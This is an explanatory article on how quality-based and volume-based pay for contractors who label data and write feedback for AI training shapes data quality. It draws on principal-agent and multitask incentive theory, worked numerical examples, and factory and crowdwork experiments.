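# How quality-based pay for contractors affects AI labelling and feedback data

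## Who labels data for AI systems, and how their pay depends on quality

Data annotation means adding human judgements to data used to train AI systems. Annotators mark objects in photographs, write example answers to questions, and judge which of two chatbot replies is better. Most are contractors who get the work through a data vendor, a firm that recruits annotators and sells what they produce to AI companies. Pay is quality-based when an evaluation of an annotator's work affects their rate, their bonuses, whether the work is rejected, or their access to further work.

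Economists would call the payer a principal and the annotator an agent whose effort the principal cannot see. A vendor can count the labels an annotator submits, but it cannot see whether the annotator read the texts before labelling them. It has to infer care from the finished work, and how well it can do this varies a good deal between kinds of task.

### Three kinds of work, and how each enters training

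An AI model is a very large set of numbers. Developers train it by adjusting these numbers so that its outputs more closely match the examples they supply or score higher on their tests.

The simplest annotation tasks have a right answer. For example, an annotator draws a box round each pedestrian in a street photograph, and training adjusts a driving system until its own boxes match. For a long time, vendors sent this work to countries with cheap labour. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) is about an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who interviewed a Venezuelan computing teacher. The teacher labelled pictures of cars and streets during the pandemic and made a little over $2 on his first day.

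Chatbot developers also need written example answers. A pharmacist, for example, might be asked whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a certain blood-pressure drug, and write the reply a good assistant would give. Developers then train a language model, a system that produces text piece by piece, to write as the pharmacist did. A feature from The Verge and New York Magazine, excerpted in beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*, credits ChatGPT's early fluency to thousands of people who wrote such examples and graded the chatbot's replies for vendors such as Scale AI and Surge AI.

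In a preference judgement, the annotator reads a prompt and two responses, such as a blunt explanation of a tax rule and a longer, friendlier one, and picks the better response. Records of these choices are called preference data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents each record as four items: the prompt, the two responses, and a label of 1 or 0 that shows which response the annotator preferred.

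Developers rarely have enough annotators to judge everything a model writes during training, so they use the preference data to train a stand-in, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If the two replies have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(annotator prefers the first) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that an annotator is equally likely to choose either, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human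 feedback. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the same pairs of answers without a separate reward model. In both methods, the annotators' choices, including careless ones, determine which answers the language model is trained to favour.

Carelessness is hard to spot when annotators choose between two replies. In Liu and colleagues' model, a careful annotator prefers the first reply with the same probability as the population at large, while a careless one picks at random and so still chooses the more popular reply half the time. A single label is therefore almost no evidence of whether the annotator read the replies.

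The mix of work has shifted since about the start of 2025. According to the feature in beSpacific, chatbots trained on human grades had become good at sounding clever but were not reliable enough to use, except in software, where a computer can run the code and check the result. No comparable check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies paid professionals billions of dollars in all to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields. A Chinese version of the feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a former content marketer, under the pseudonym Katya, who joined a project of several hundred people. They wrote questions that a user might ask, then the ideal answer, then a long list of what made it ideal. A single task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

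### From AI company to contractor

The AI company orders the data, the vendor organises the work, and the contractor does it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the vendors. Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, whose Outlier platform produces data for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients of Mercor. Contractors can also reach a vendor through a recruiter. One contractor, Katya, came to Mercor through a copywriting advertisement from the recruiter Crossing Hurdles.

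One annotator's managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and she did not know whose model she was training or what the project was for. An annotator in that position has the instructions and perhaps a score to go by, but little chance of working toward their purpose. The vendor gains from work that the client accepts, which may not be the work that improves the client's model.

Mercor's network is far larger than the number of contractors who have work at any one time. Brendan Foody, its chief executive, announced in November 2026 that the company had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, and in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) he put its network at more than five million experts. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star in August, put the number of contractors at 30,000, about 0.6% of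 the later network figure, and their total pay at more than $4 million a day. That is roughly $130 per contractor per day, or an hour and a half's work at $90 an hour, which Mercor gives as its average contracted rate.

It is less certain how much of the client's money reaches the contractor. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts contractor payouts at 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue. Mercor says it pays contractors at least $4 million a day, or about $120 million a month. That is nearer half of the $250 million in gross sales that Foody has claimed for the latest month, as reported in NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. The two shares need not conflict, because Mercor's payout figure is a minimum. Mercor's main rivals are at least as large by valuation. Scale AI was valued at about $29 billion in June 2025, and Forbes estimates Surge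 AI's value at about $24 billion. Outlier alone has more than 900,000 freelancers.

Pay varies with credentials, country and platform. Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States who evaluate AI answers, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania, and up to $7.50 for Tagalog in the Philippines. The Wall Street Journal reported, in an article Mint carried in January 2026, that Mercor was offering dermatologists as much as $250 and poets $150. For law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* recorded a median of $300 at Surge AI but $24 at a smaller vendor, Volga Partners, on 4 December 2026.

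These are all advertised rates, and actual earnings can be very different. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the advocacy group TechEquity and a branch of the Communications Workers of America union, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. They reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for time without tasks. Someone at both medians who waits eight unpaid hours a week earns less than $12 for each hour at the desk. The survey is small and covered a different part of the trade from the specialists in Mercor's advertisements, so it is better evidence about pay across the industry than about Mercor's rates.

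### The forms that quality-based pay takes

A bonus is the most direct form of quality-based pay. The payer either adds a fixed sum when measured quality passes a threshold (a threshold bonus) or raises pay in proportion to measured quality (linear pay). Many bonuses reward something other than quality. Thomas Le Bonniec of the research collective DiPLab, who studied Outlier for two years, told Reuters that workers described offers of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Even an annotator who worked all 24 hours would have only about seven minutes per task. Such a bonus rewards volume and gives annotators a reason to be less careful.

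Payers can also reject a finished piece of work, in which case the annotator gets nothing for the time it took. They can withhold pay for reasons other than quality, as with the contractor in Bianet's account who lost her pay on tasks that ran over a shortened time limit.

Under tiered rates, an annotator's past scores determine their future hourly rate. A freelancer's account in The Real News Network's *how companies in the global north use online gig work* describes such a scheme in a related job, writing research reports for business clients. Researchers earned between $12.75 and $21.25 an hour, and the highest rate went to those with an audit score of at least 19 out of 20. Fellow freelancers audited the reports against set criteria. The top rate was two-thirds higher than the bottom one, so a mark or two from a colleague could affect a researcher's income more than several extra hours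 of work.

Payers can also decide who gets work and who keeps it. Mercor applicants have a video interview with an AI system, and the company claims to accept only 1% to 2% of them. Outlier's terms let it delay or suspend payment during an investigation, and close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason. That could include low scores, though the terms are not evidence of how often Outlier removes people for them.

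An hourly rate may look like the opposite of quality-based pay, since a careless hour earns as much as a careful one. Removal for low scores changes that, because the careless hour puts later hours at risk. The expected cost of carelessness to the annotator is

(rise in the chance of removal) × (hours of work still to come) × (this rate − the rate at the next-best job).

An annotator who earns $90 an hour, expects to work 20 hours a week for ten more weeks, and could otherwise earn $15 an hour would lose $15,000 if she were removed (200 hours × $75). If careless work raises her chance of removal by ten percentage points, it costs her $1,500 in expectation. Even if her contract doesn't mention quality, she has the same incentive to raise her score as she would from a $15,000 bonus that careless work made ten percentage points less likely.

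Annotators have less reason to work carefully if they expect their project to end or their pay to fall whatever their scores, because they have fewer well-paid hours to lose. Katya's first project stopped two days after she began, and some days later a supervisor told everyone on it that it was over. Posada's essay cites a designer who labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended. Within days, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

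Vendors that pay by the hour have to check the hours worked as well as the quality of the work. Mercor requires time-tracking software, partly to catch contractors who let an AI system do the critique for them. The privacy group noyb alleged in October 2026 that Outlier runs up to 19 trackers, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements. Scale AI rejected the allegations, saying that it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*). Keystroke records can show that a contractor was at the desk, but they don't directly measure whether her judgement was sound.

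### Four ways to evaluate work for pay

Liu and colleagues explain why paying annotators for what their work contributes to the finished model, though ideal, fails for preference data. The model's performance is known only late, reflects the labels of many annotators, and is a noisy measure of any one person's effort. Vendors therefore need something they can measure sooner and for each annotator separately.

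When a task has right answers, the payer can mix in gold questions, which are items whose answers it already knows. For example, if a vendor has established that a photograph contains three pedestrians, an annotator who marks two has made a mistake. The check is inexpensive and hard to dispute, but it covers only items whose answers someone has worked out beforehand.

A payer can check agreement without an answer key by giving the same item to several annotators and comparing their responses, or by showing one annotator the same item twice. This method is less reliable for preference work because two careful people may prefer different replies. When two labels differ, the payer cannot tell from the difference alone whether it reflects a mistake or a difference in taste. Liu and colleagues cite noise above 20% in many preference datasets.

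A reviewer's grade suits longer work, such as the answers and criteria that Katya wrote. Another person reads the work and scores it against the instructions. The reviewer can assess far more than an answer key can cover, but is limited by what they know and have time to check.

The payer can also require the work to pass a test that doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. For example, a program might have to compile and print the right output. Such a test covers only the cases someone thought to try, so code can pass it and still fail on other cases.

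None of these methods measures exactly what the payer wants. Observability is how closely an evaluation tracks the wanted quality. Suppose the client wants a correct medical answer, but a reviewer with a few minutes sees only its length, tidy headings and citations. These are visible markers, meaning features that are easy to see and usually accompany quality. An annotator whose income depends on the grade can spend half an hour checking the dosage or two minutes adding references. If both raise the grade equally, the annotator has more reason to add references, because that takes less time. Any quality-based pay scheme can therefore lead annotators to produce the markers that evaluators look for instead of meeting the client's standard.

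## Why pay tied to a measure can buy the measure instead of the quality

Economists studied this problem in factories, schools and sales offices long before companies paid people to train chatbots. In a 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", Steven Kerr collected examples of it among soldiers, doctors, professors and the directors of orphanages. He particularly blamed organisations' habits of looking for simple numerical standards and giving too much weight to the parts of a job that are easy to see. In *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) reviews how economists later turned Kerr's observation into a theory.

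Gibbons adds cases from American companies. Managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received a bonus only if their division's earnings had risen since the year before. They produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at some cost to the firm. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised, and mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they didn't need. The Heinz managers improved the figure without doing more useful work, while the Sears mechanics did extra work that was of no use to the customer. An annotator who adds ten irrelevant references to a medical answer to earn a bonus is closer to the mechanics, because her extra work makes the answer no more correct.

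### The principal-agent model

In the standard model, the principal and the agent first agree on a contract. The agent then decides how hard to work, chance also affects the result, and the principal pays for the result without seeing the effort. Under linear pay, the wage is

w = s + b·y,

where s is a fixed salary, y is output and b is the bonus rate. If b is 0, the agent has a secure income but no financial reason to try harder. If b is 1, she keeps the full value of anything extra she produces, but she also bears all the risk. An annotator on such a contract would lose income in a week of unusually hard prompts, however carefully she worked.

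The best bonus rate is a compromise between effort and security. In the version that Gibbons sets out, it is

b* = 1 / (1 + r·σ²·c″).

Here r is how strongly the agent dislikes risk, σ² is the variance that luck adds to output, and c″ is how quickly extra effort gets harder for her. If all three equal 1, the best rate is 0.5, and tripling the variance lowers it to 0.25.

More effort always helps the principal in this model, because y stands for everything the principal cares about apart from wages. Gibbons considers that a strong assumption, since principals can rarely measure an agent's whole contribution. An AI company can't do so for one annotator's preference labels. It has to base pay on some other measure p, such as a reviewer's grade, so the wage becomes w = s + b·p. The annotator gains from raising p, whether or not y rises with it.

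The structure of the contract can also cause problems. A threshold bonus can work very well if the worker makes only one decision about effort. But someone who works day by day can watch her running total, and once she passes the threshold she has no financial reason to keep trying. The same problem can arise in contracts based on gold questions if the annotator knows her score so far.

### Effort on the wrong parts of the job

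Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, extended the model to jobs with several parts. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in order to teach the basic skills that appear in standardised tests. Both could be right, because when a job has several parts, pay affects how people divide their effort as well as how hard they work.

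Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes a performance measure by these two properties. Risk comes from luck in the measure. Distortion is the gap between the effort that raises the measure and the effort that raises value to the principal. Gibbons presents a simple version of this kind of model, and a small example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Suppose an annotator writes answers to medical questions. She can put effort into visible features such as layout and references (e₁), or into checking the facts, which the reviewer mostly cannot see (e₂). The value of the answer to the client, the reviewer's grade, and the cost of the effort to the annotator are

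value = e₁ + 2e₂

grade = 2e₁ + 0.5e₂

cost = ½(e₁² + e₂²).

A unit of checking is therefore worth twice as much to the client as a unit of visible effort, but it adds only a quarter as much to the grade.

If the client could see and direct both kinds of effort, it would ask for more of each until the next unit cost as much as it was worth. With this cost formula, it would ask for one unit of visible effort and two of checking. The work would be worth 5 and cost 2.5, leaving a surplus of 2.5 for the client and the annotator to share.

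If the client pays b for each point of the grade, a unit of visible effort earns the annotator 2b and a unit of checking earns her 0.5b, so she chooses e₁ = 2b and e₂ = 0.5b. She does four times as much visible work as checking, although the client wants twice as much checking as visible work. A higher bonus rate makes her do more of both but leaves the ratio at four to one.

The surplus at rate b is 3b − 2.125b². It peaks at 1.06, or 42% of the possible 2.5, when b is about 0.71. Above that rate, the extra effort costs more than it is worth to the client. The surplus falls to 0.88 at a rate of 1 and is negative beyond about 1.41, which makes the scheme worse than not tying pay to the measure at all.

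The 42% figure can be explained with a graph whose two axes are the two kinds of effort. An arrow from the origin to (1, 2) represents the client's value, and an arrow from the origin to (2, 0.5) represents the grade. The angle between them, θ, is about 49°. The annotator's effort always lies along the grade arrow, and the bonus rate determines only how far along it she goes. The client's ideal effort lies at the tip of the value arrow.

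With this cost formula, the surplus lost is half the squared distance between those two points. The best bonus rate therefore takes the annotator to the point on the grade line that is closest to the client's ideal, where a line drawn from the tip of the value arrow meets the grade line at a right angle. The distance from the origin to that point is cos θ times the length of the value arrow, and since surplus depends on the square of length,

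share of the possible surplus = cos²θ.

For these arrows, cos θ is 3 / (√5 × √4.25), or about 0.65, and its square is 0.42.

No bonus rate can raise the share above that limit, so a client that wants more than 42% has to change the measure. Doubling every grade makes no difference, because the best bonus rate halves and the surplus stays the same. But if reviewers get enough time to check facts, and the grade becomes e₁ + e₂, the angle falls to about 18° and the share rises to 90%. The surplus goes up from 1.06 to 2.25, so the extra reviewing is worth up to 1.19 per answer.

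A vendor might check whether its grades are good enough by comparing them with an expert's audit of the same work. Gibbons credits Baker with showing why a close match could mislead. Two measures can rise and fall together because the same outside events affect both, as a company's earnings and share price do over a business cycle. In annotation, easy questions tend to produce both correct answers and good grades, so the two could be highly correlated even if an annotator could raise her grade just by adding references. To set pay, the vendor needs to know what annotators would do to get a higher grade.

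Annotators may also know more than reviewers about which answers need careful work. An annotator can see that a question about drug interactions needs an hour of checking and a question about stretching exercises does not. If the reviewer gives both answers the same quick look, the annotator gains nothing by spending the hour on the drug question. Baker's 1992 article analysed a similar problem, where the agent chooses different actions in different circumstances and the principal can't tell the circumstances apart. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that this is mathematically the same as a job with several parts.

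### When visible and hidden effort compete

In that example, the bonus wastes effort but doesn't reduce checking, because the annotator would do none without it and does 0.35 units at the best rate. Gibbons notes that his cost formula leaves out a potentially important case, in which more of one kind of effort makes the other kind harder. This seems common in annotation, since half an hour spent on formatting leaves half an hour less for looking up dosages.

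Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for different parts of a job competing for a worker's effort. They also drop the usual assumption that people do nothing unless rewarded. A worker may enjoy the job up to a point, and so put in some effort even on a fixed wage. This matters little in a job with one part but a lot in a job with several, because a bonus for one part can draw away effort the worker was already giving to another.

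To see this, change the example. The annotator now earns b for each unit of visible effort and nothing for checking, but she takes pride in getting facts right, and each unit of checking gives her satisfaction worth 1. Her cost is

½(e₁² + e₂²) + 0.5e₁e₂,

where the last term makes each kind of effort more tiring the more she does of the other. She increases both until the next unit costs her what it brings in:

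e₁ + 0.5e₂ = b

e₂ + 0.5e₁ = 1.

For any rate b between 0.5 and 2, the solution is e₁ = (4b − 2)/3 and e₂ = (4 − 2b)/3. Below 0.5 the bonus is too small to affect her, so she does one unit of checking and no visible work. In the table, the value to the client is again e₁ + 2e₂.

| Bonus rate b | Visible effort | Hidden checking | Value to client | Cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
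| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.00 |

As the rate rises from 0.5 to 2, visible effort rises from 0 to 2, but the value of the work stays at 2. Each unit of visible effort displaces half a unit of checking, which is worth twice as much per unit, so the gain and the loss cancel out. The annotator's work also becomes four times as burdensome, and she loses the satisfaction of checking. A client that looked only at visible effort would think the bonus had worked, but it would do best to offer no bonus, or one too small to change what she does.

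Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a general formula for the best bonus rate on the measured part of a job when the principal cannot measure the other part. Its numerator is

B₁ − B₂·(C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort is worth to the principal, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. In the example, the numerator, B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂, is 1 − 2 × 0.5, or zero. If a unit of checking were worth 3, the numerator would be negative, and any bonus large enough to affect the annotator would reduce the value of her work. If a unit of checking were worth only 0.5, the value of her work would double as the rate rose from 0.5 to 1, and a bonus could be worth paying.

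C₁₂ can also be negative, meaning that effort on one part makes the other part easier. The best bonus rate is then higher than it would be if the two were independent. For example, if the client requires the exact sentence that supports each dosage, an annotator has done most of the checking by the time she finds it. If the client only requires three references, she can more easily supply them without reading them.

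The argument for weak incentives is strongest when the unmeasured part of a job is essential. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his attention to detail, and a job with no attention to detail is worth nothing. The builder is willing to work a certain amount without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides his time, so on a fixed wage he will follow the owner's instructions about both parts. Even the smallest bonus for finishing on time makes him put all his time into speed, so the best contract has no bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home renovation contracts so rarely include a bonus for timely completion, while commercial building contracts, where buyers can specify and monitor quality, commonly do. A medical answer with the wrong dosage is a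 similar case, because good formatting doesn't make up for the mistake.

This effect depends on what people do without a bonus. If the annotator in the example took no pride in checking, she would do none with or without a bonus, so a bonus for visible effort would have no hidden effort to displace. Some annotators don't know whose model they are training or what their project is for, so they may take less pride in their work than a pharmacist who answers her own customers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also expect employers to rely more on performance pay when people work from home, because employers have less control over what else they do with their time. This favours stronger incentives for annotators, although the difficulty of measuring quality favours weaker ones.

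If low grades can still get an annotator removed from the project, switching to a flat hourly rate is not enough to weaken her incentive to aim for high grades. The vendor would also have to rely less on grades when it decides who stays.

Ownership matters more here than formal contractor status. Holmstrom and Milgrom define an independent contractor as someone who owns the assets they work with, and so has a reason to look after their long-term value. They cite fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentives, though the restaurants are otherwise very similar. A strong incentive to sell today does less damage when the seller also benefits from the restaurant's long-term value. An annotator is legally a contractor but has no stake in the model she helps to train. In this respect she is more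 like the salaried manager, for whom the theory recommends weak incentives.

Principals have other ways to direct effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one person and the rest to another, and tying the first person's pay more strongly to performance. A vendor could pay one group of annotators for each answer they format and another group by the hour to check facts. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a reply to Kerr, criticizes much of the research on accounting and management control since his article for reducing the reward system to incentive pay and largely ceasing to examine the other methods companies use.

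### What happened in factories and other workplaces

The theory predicts that a bonus for quantity will reduce quality if the payer cannot see quality. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* at five manufacturers in Fujian, China. Their data include more than 2,200 observations of 126 workers who made satellite navigation devices, alarms and clocks. The firms normally inspected only a small sample of products and couldn't tell who had made a faulty one. For the experiment, the researchers secretly hired inspectors who checked every unit and recorded who had made it. Workers could earn a bonus of roughly 40% of base salary for higher output in some periods, but not in the control periods.

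Workers produced 16.2% more per hour with the bonus, but their defect rate rose by 72.4%. The effect depended on workers' base pay. Workers on a flat hourly wage raised output by 29.0% and their defect rate by 97.0%. Workers who already earned a piece rate, a fixed sum for each unit, raised output by only 3.7%, and the change in their defect rate was not statistically significant. In the version published in 2018, Hong and colleagues again report a significant loss of quality only among flat-rate workers.

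The bonus probably had little effect on piece-rate workers because they were already working close to their top speed. Their result is therefore weak evidence that piece rates are harmless, since they may have given up some quality for speed before the experiment began. The flat-rate workers are probably the better comparison for an AI company that pays by the hour and adds a volume bonus like those Outlier workers have described.

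A large percentage rise in defects can still be worth accepting if defects are rare. Suppose that 2 of every 100 units were faulty at the start. With the average changes in the experiment, workers would make about 116 units in the same time, 4 of them faulty. The factory would have 14 more good units and 2 more bad ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of the bonus and the damage a faulty unit does, and Hong and colleagues did not assess whether the schemes were profitable. The damage may be harder to estimate for training data, because customers don't return bad labels as they do faulty products.

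Part of the rise in output may also have come from attention rather than money. An encouraging letter with no bonus attached raised productivity by 9% over the period before it, and the effect lasted for the whole experimental session. A vendor that compares the months before and after announcing a bonus could easily credit the money with an improvement that a letter would have produced.

Many earlier studies had found little or no loss of quality, and Hong and colleagues argue that this is because payers in those studies could usually see the quality of the work. Two members of the team had previously run an experiment in one of the same factories, on tasks whose quality managers could observe, and found no sign that a quantity bonus reduced it. Hong and colleagues also cite a study by Chetty, Saez and Sándor of academics who reviewed papers for an economics journal. Paying the reviewers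 to meet a deadline made them much faster and did not affect the quality of their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were. But their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know who they were, became slightly shorter, even though the reviewers were presumably conscientious people.

Other results are harder to explain by observability alone. In experiments in Kenya and India, paying teachers for performance improved the results it rewarded without harming the others, contrary to the fear that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. Al-Ubaydli, Andersen, Gneezy and List found in a 2012 study that workers did better-quality work on a piece rate than on a flat wage. One possible reason is that workers rarely know how closely an employer checks their work. If they take a piece rate as a sign that the employer can monitor quality well, they may be more careful, even though the rate rewards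 only quantity. An annotator who believes that somebody audits her answers has a reason to check them even if nobody does, though she may stop once she finds out.

Generous pay can also improve quality without being tied to performance. In a study by Kim and Slonim, a high flat wage improved the quality of data-entry work without changing the quantity. Hong and colleagues caution that some of the studies with favourable results used temporary or irregular workers, so the findings may have little bearing on long-term jobs. But annotators often work on short projects, so the results are more relevant to them than to factory employees.

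### The effort pay draws and the people it attracts

Performance pay can also change who does the work. Gibbons cites a study by Edward Lazear of a firm that installed car windscreens and moved from salaries to piece rates. Output rose, partly because workers had more reason to work hard and partly because the firm attracted and kept people who did well under piece rates. The work suited this kind of pay. Gibbons notes that the job was narrow and easy to monitor, and according to Hong and colleagues, workers had to reinstall defective windscreens at their own cost.

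To see how the two effects combine, suppose a vendor has two annotators who write 6 and 8 good answers a day. It introduces a bonus, and each writes one more. The slower annotator then leaves for another job, and her replacement writes 9. The average has risen by two answers, from 7 to 9, with one due to effort and the other to selection.

Selection can also make things worse if the measure is poor. Suppose the annotator who gets satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of checking has a colleague with the same effort costs who gets none. On fixed pay, the careful annotator gains 0.5 on top of her salary, which is her satisfaction of 1 minus her effort cost of 0.5. Her colleague does no work and gains nothing beyond the salary. With a bonus rate of 2, both do two units of visible work and no checking, and each gains 2. The bonus is worth 1.5 to the careful annotator and 2 to her colleague, so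 if the vendor cuts the salary by 1.75 to help pay for it, she is worse off and her colleague is better off. She then has more reason to leave, and if she does, the vendor will find it harder to go back to fixed pay.

The vendor could instead choose people who care about what it can't measure. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) argues that firms do best to hire managers who favour the poorly measured parts of the job. The firm can then tie pay strongly to the well-measured parts and rely on the managers' preferences to protect the rest. In the example, if an annotator's satisfaction from checking is worth 2 per unit instead of 1, she still does 1.33 units of checking at a bonus rate of 2, and the value of her work is 4.

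Chaigneau's argument is about managers, and a company can learn a lot about a candidate for chief executive before hiring them. Vendors, by contrast, recruit annotators by the thousand, and Mercor uses an AI system for its interviews. Such an interview may be able to test whether a pharmacist knows about drug interactions, but it is much less clear whether it can identify the pharmacists who will look up an interaction when nobody is checking.

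Hong and colleagues changed the pay of workers whom the factories already employed, so their results show how a bonus affects effort, not whom a permanent bonus would attract. A vendor that compares its data from the year before a bonus with the year after will measure both effects combined. To separate them, it has to follow the same annotators through the change, or recruit everyone on the same terms and then choose at random who gets the bonus.

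## What randomised experiments show about bonuses and label quality

Many researchers have tested bonuses by assigning them at random on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for anything from a cent to a few dollars. The person or company that posts a task, called the requester, can reject a worker's submission. The worker then loses the payment, and her approval rating, the share of her past work that requesters have accepted, goes down. Many requesters admit only workers with high ratings, so a rejection can cost her more than the task pays.

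Early experiments found that incentives had little effect on quality. Mason and Watts reported in 2009 that workers who were paid more per task completed more tasks but did not do them any better. In 2011, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen incentive schemes and found that quality hardly varied between them. Four of the schemes tied pay to quality. Only one of these, which penalised workers whose answers disagreed with other people's, produced work that differed significantly from the control group's.

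Harris, however, found in 2011 that bonuses made people who judged the relevance of CVs slower and more accurate. In 2013, Yin, Chen and Sun varied the bonus from 4 cents to 32 cents, on a base payment of 1 cent, and found that larger bonuses produced no better work than smaller ones. Ho, Suri and colleagues tried to explain such conflicting results in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015), using a series of experiments that varied the bonus, the standard for earning it and the task.

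### Proofreading with planted errors

Ho and colleagues asked 1,000 workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words. They had put 20 common misspellings into each article, so they knew which ones each worker missed. The workers did not know that the errors were planted or how many there were. For each error they found, workers gave the line number, the misspelled word and the correction. The base payment was 50 cents, or about $6 an hour at a reasonable pace.

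All workers saw the same description before accepting the task and were randomly assigned to a pay scheme afterwards. One group got no bonus, another got an extra $1 regardless of what they found, and a third could earn an extra $1 by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found. About half the workers in each group were also guaranteed their base payment if they found at least one error. The first error appeared before line 3, so meeting this condition took almost no work.

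Among workers without the guarantee, those with the performance bonus found an average of 1.3 more errors than those with no bonus, a modest gain equal to 6.5% of the errors planted. If the bonus had no effect, chance would produce a gain at least that large only about 4% of the time (p = 0.042).

The unconditional dollar also led workers to find 1.3 more errors, but the requester paid each of those workers $1.50, compared with an average of 97 cents under the performance bonus. That average implies that about 47% of workers earned the bonus. Each additional error therefore cost about 36 cents with the performance bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional payment.

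It is not clear why people would read more carefully for money they will get anyway. They may have been grateful for the surprise, since they learned of the extra dollar only after accepting the task. An earlier study by Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra found something similar on another platform. Workers who accepted a job at $3 an hour and then heard they would get $4 did better than workers who knew about the $4 from the start.

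Ho and colleagues tested this with a different task, in which workers judged whether the pictures in each of 20 pairs were identical. They recruited workers and then invited each one to a randomly chosen version of the task, so nobody could pick the best-paid version. Workers who knew from the start that they would get $1.50 did about as well as those who accepted the task for 50 cents and then learned they would get an extra dollar. Both groups did better than workers paid only 50 cents, so surprise does not explain the improvement. Workers who could earn $1 by getting 80% of the pairs right did better than all three other groups.

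The effect of guaranteeing base pay suggests another explanation. With the guarantee, workers found 1.5 fewer errors if they had no bonus and 1.3 fewer if they had the unconditional dollar. Ho and colleagues conclude that ordinary fixed pay acts as "implicit performance-based pay": workers treat it as if it already depended on quality, because they think a requester may reject poor work. This would also explain why a higher fixed payment improves quality, since a worker who fears rejection has more to lose. The same reasoning applies to an annotator on an hourly rate who thinks low scores could get her removed.

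Because one error was enough under the guarantee, some workers may also have concluded that the requester expected little. This experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the loss of fear.

Higher fixed pay does not always improve performance, even when workers can clearly do better by trying harder. In *When Does More Money Work?*, Ye, You and Robert (2017) offered 152 workers either 40 cents or $1 for two short tasks. One was to click a moving green button as many times as possible in two minutes, and the other was to read the instructions closely enough to notice an unusual request. Workers on the higher rate thought their pay was fairer and were more satisfied, but they did not click more often (the correlation between pay and clicks was −0.05). This fits the idea of implicit performance pay, because few workers would expect a requester to reject their work for clicking slowly.

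Ye and colleagues argue that pay improves clicking indirectly, by making workers feel fairly treated, and they report a statistical link consistent with this. But workers rated the fairness of their pay after they had finished, and one statement they rated was that the payment was justified given their performance. How quickly they had clicked may therefore have affected how fair they thought their pay was.

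### Thresholds and the size of the bonus

In the next experiment, Ho and colleagues kept the bonus at $1 and changed what workers had to do to earn it. The bonus again improved the work when workers had to find 75% of the errors that others found. On average, they found 1.2 more errors than workers with no bonus. With a threshold of 25%, they found 1.1 more, though this difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.082). When workers had to find every error that others found, their results did not differ clearly from those of the 75% group or of workers with no bonus. Some may have decided that they could not earn the bonus.

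Another group could earn the $1 bonus by finding five errors. Each article contained 20 planted errors, so 25% of the errors that others found could be at most five, and the two standards were almost the same. Yet workers who had to find five errors found 1.9 fewer than those who had to find 25% of what others found (p < 0.001). By subtraction, they also found about 0.8 fewer than workers offered no bonus, but that gap is too small to rely on in groups of this size.

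The workers with the fixed target reported errors just as far down the page as the 25% group, so they seem to have read to the end with less care rather than stopping once they had five errors. A worker who must find a quarter of what other people find, without knowing the total, may guess that she needs eight or ten. A vendor that announces an exact pass mark removes this reason to aim higher. It is less clear that a vague target would keep working for months, since each of these workers did the task only once. An annotator who sees her results every week will eventually work out the pass mark.

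The size of the bonus also mattered. With the threshold at 75%, Ho and colleagues offered 5 cents, 50 cents or $1. Five cents had little or no effect, and $1 had only slightly more effect than 50 cents. Across the whole range, workers found about 1.4 more errors for each extra dollar of bonus.

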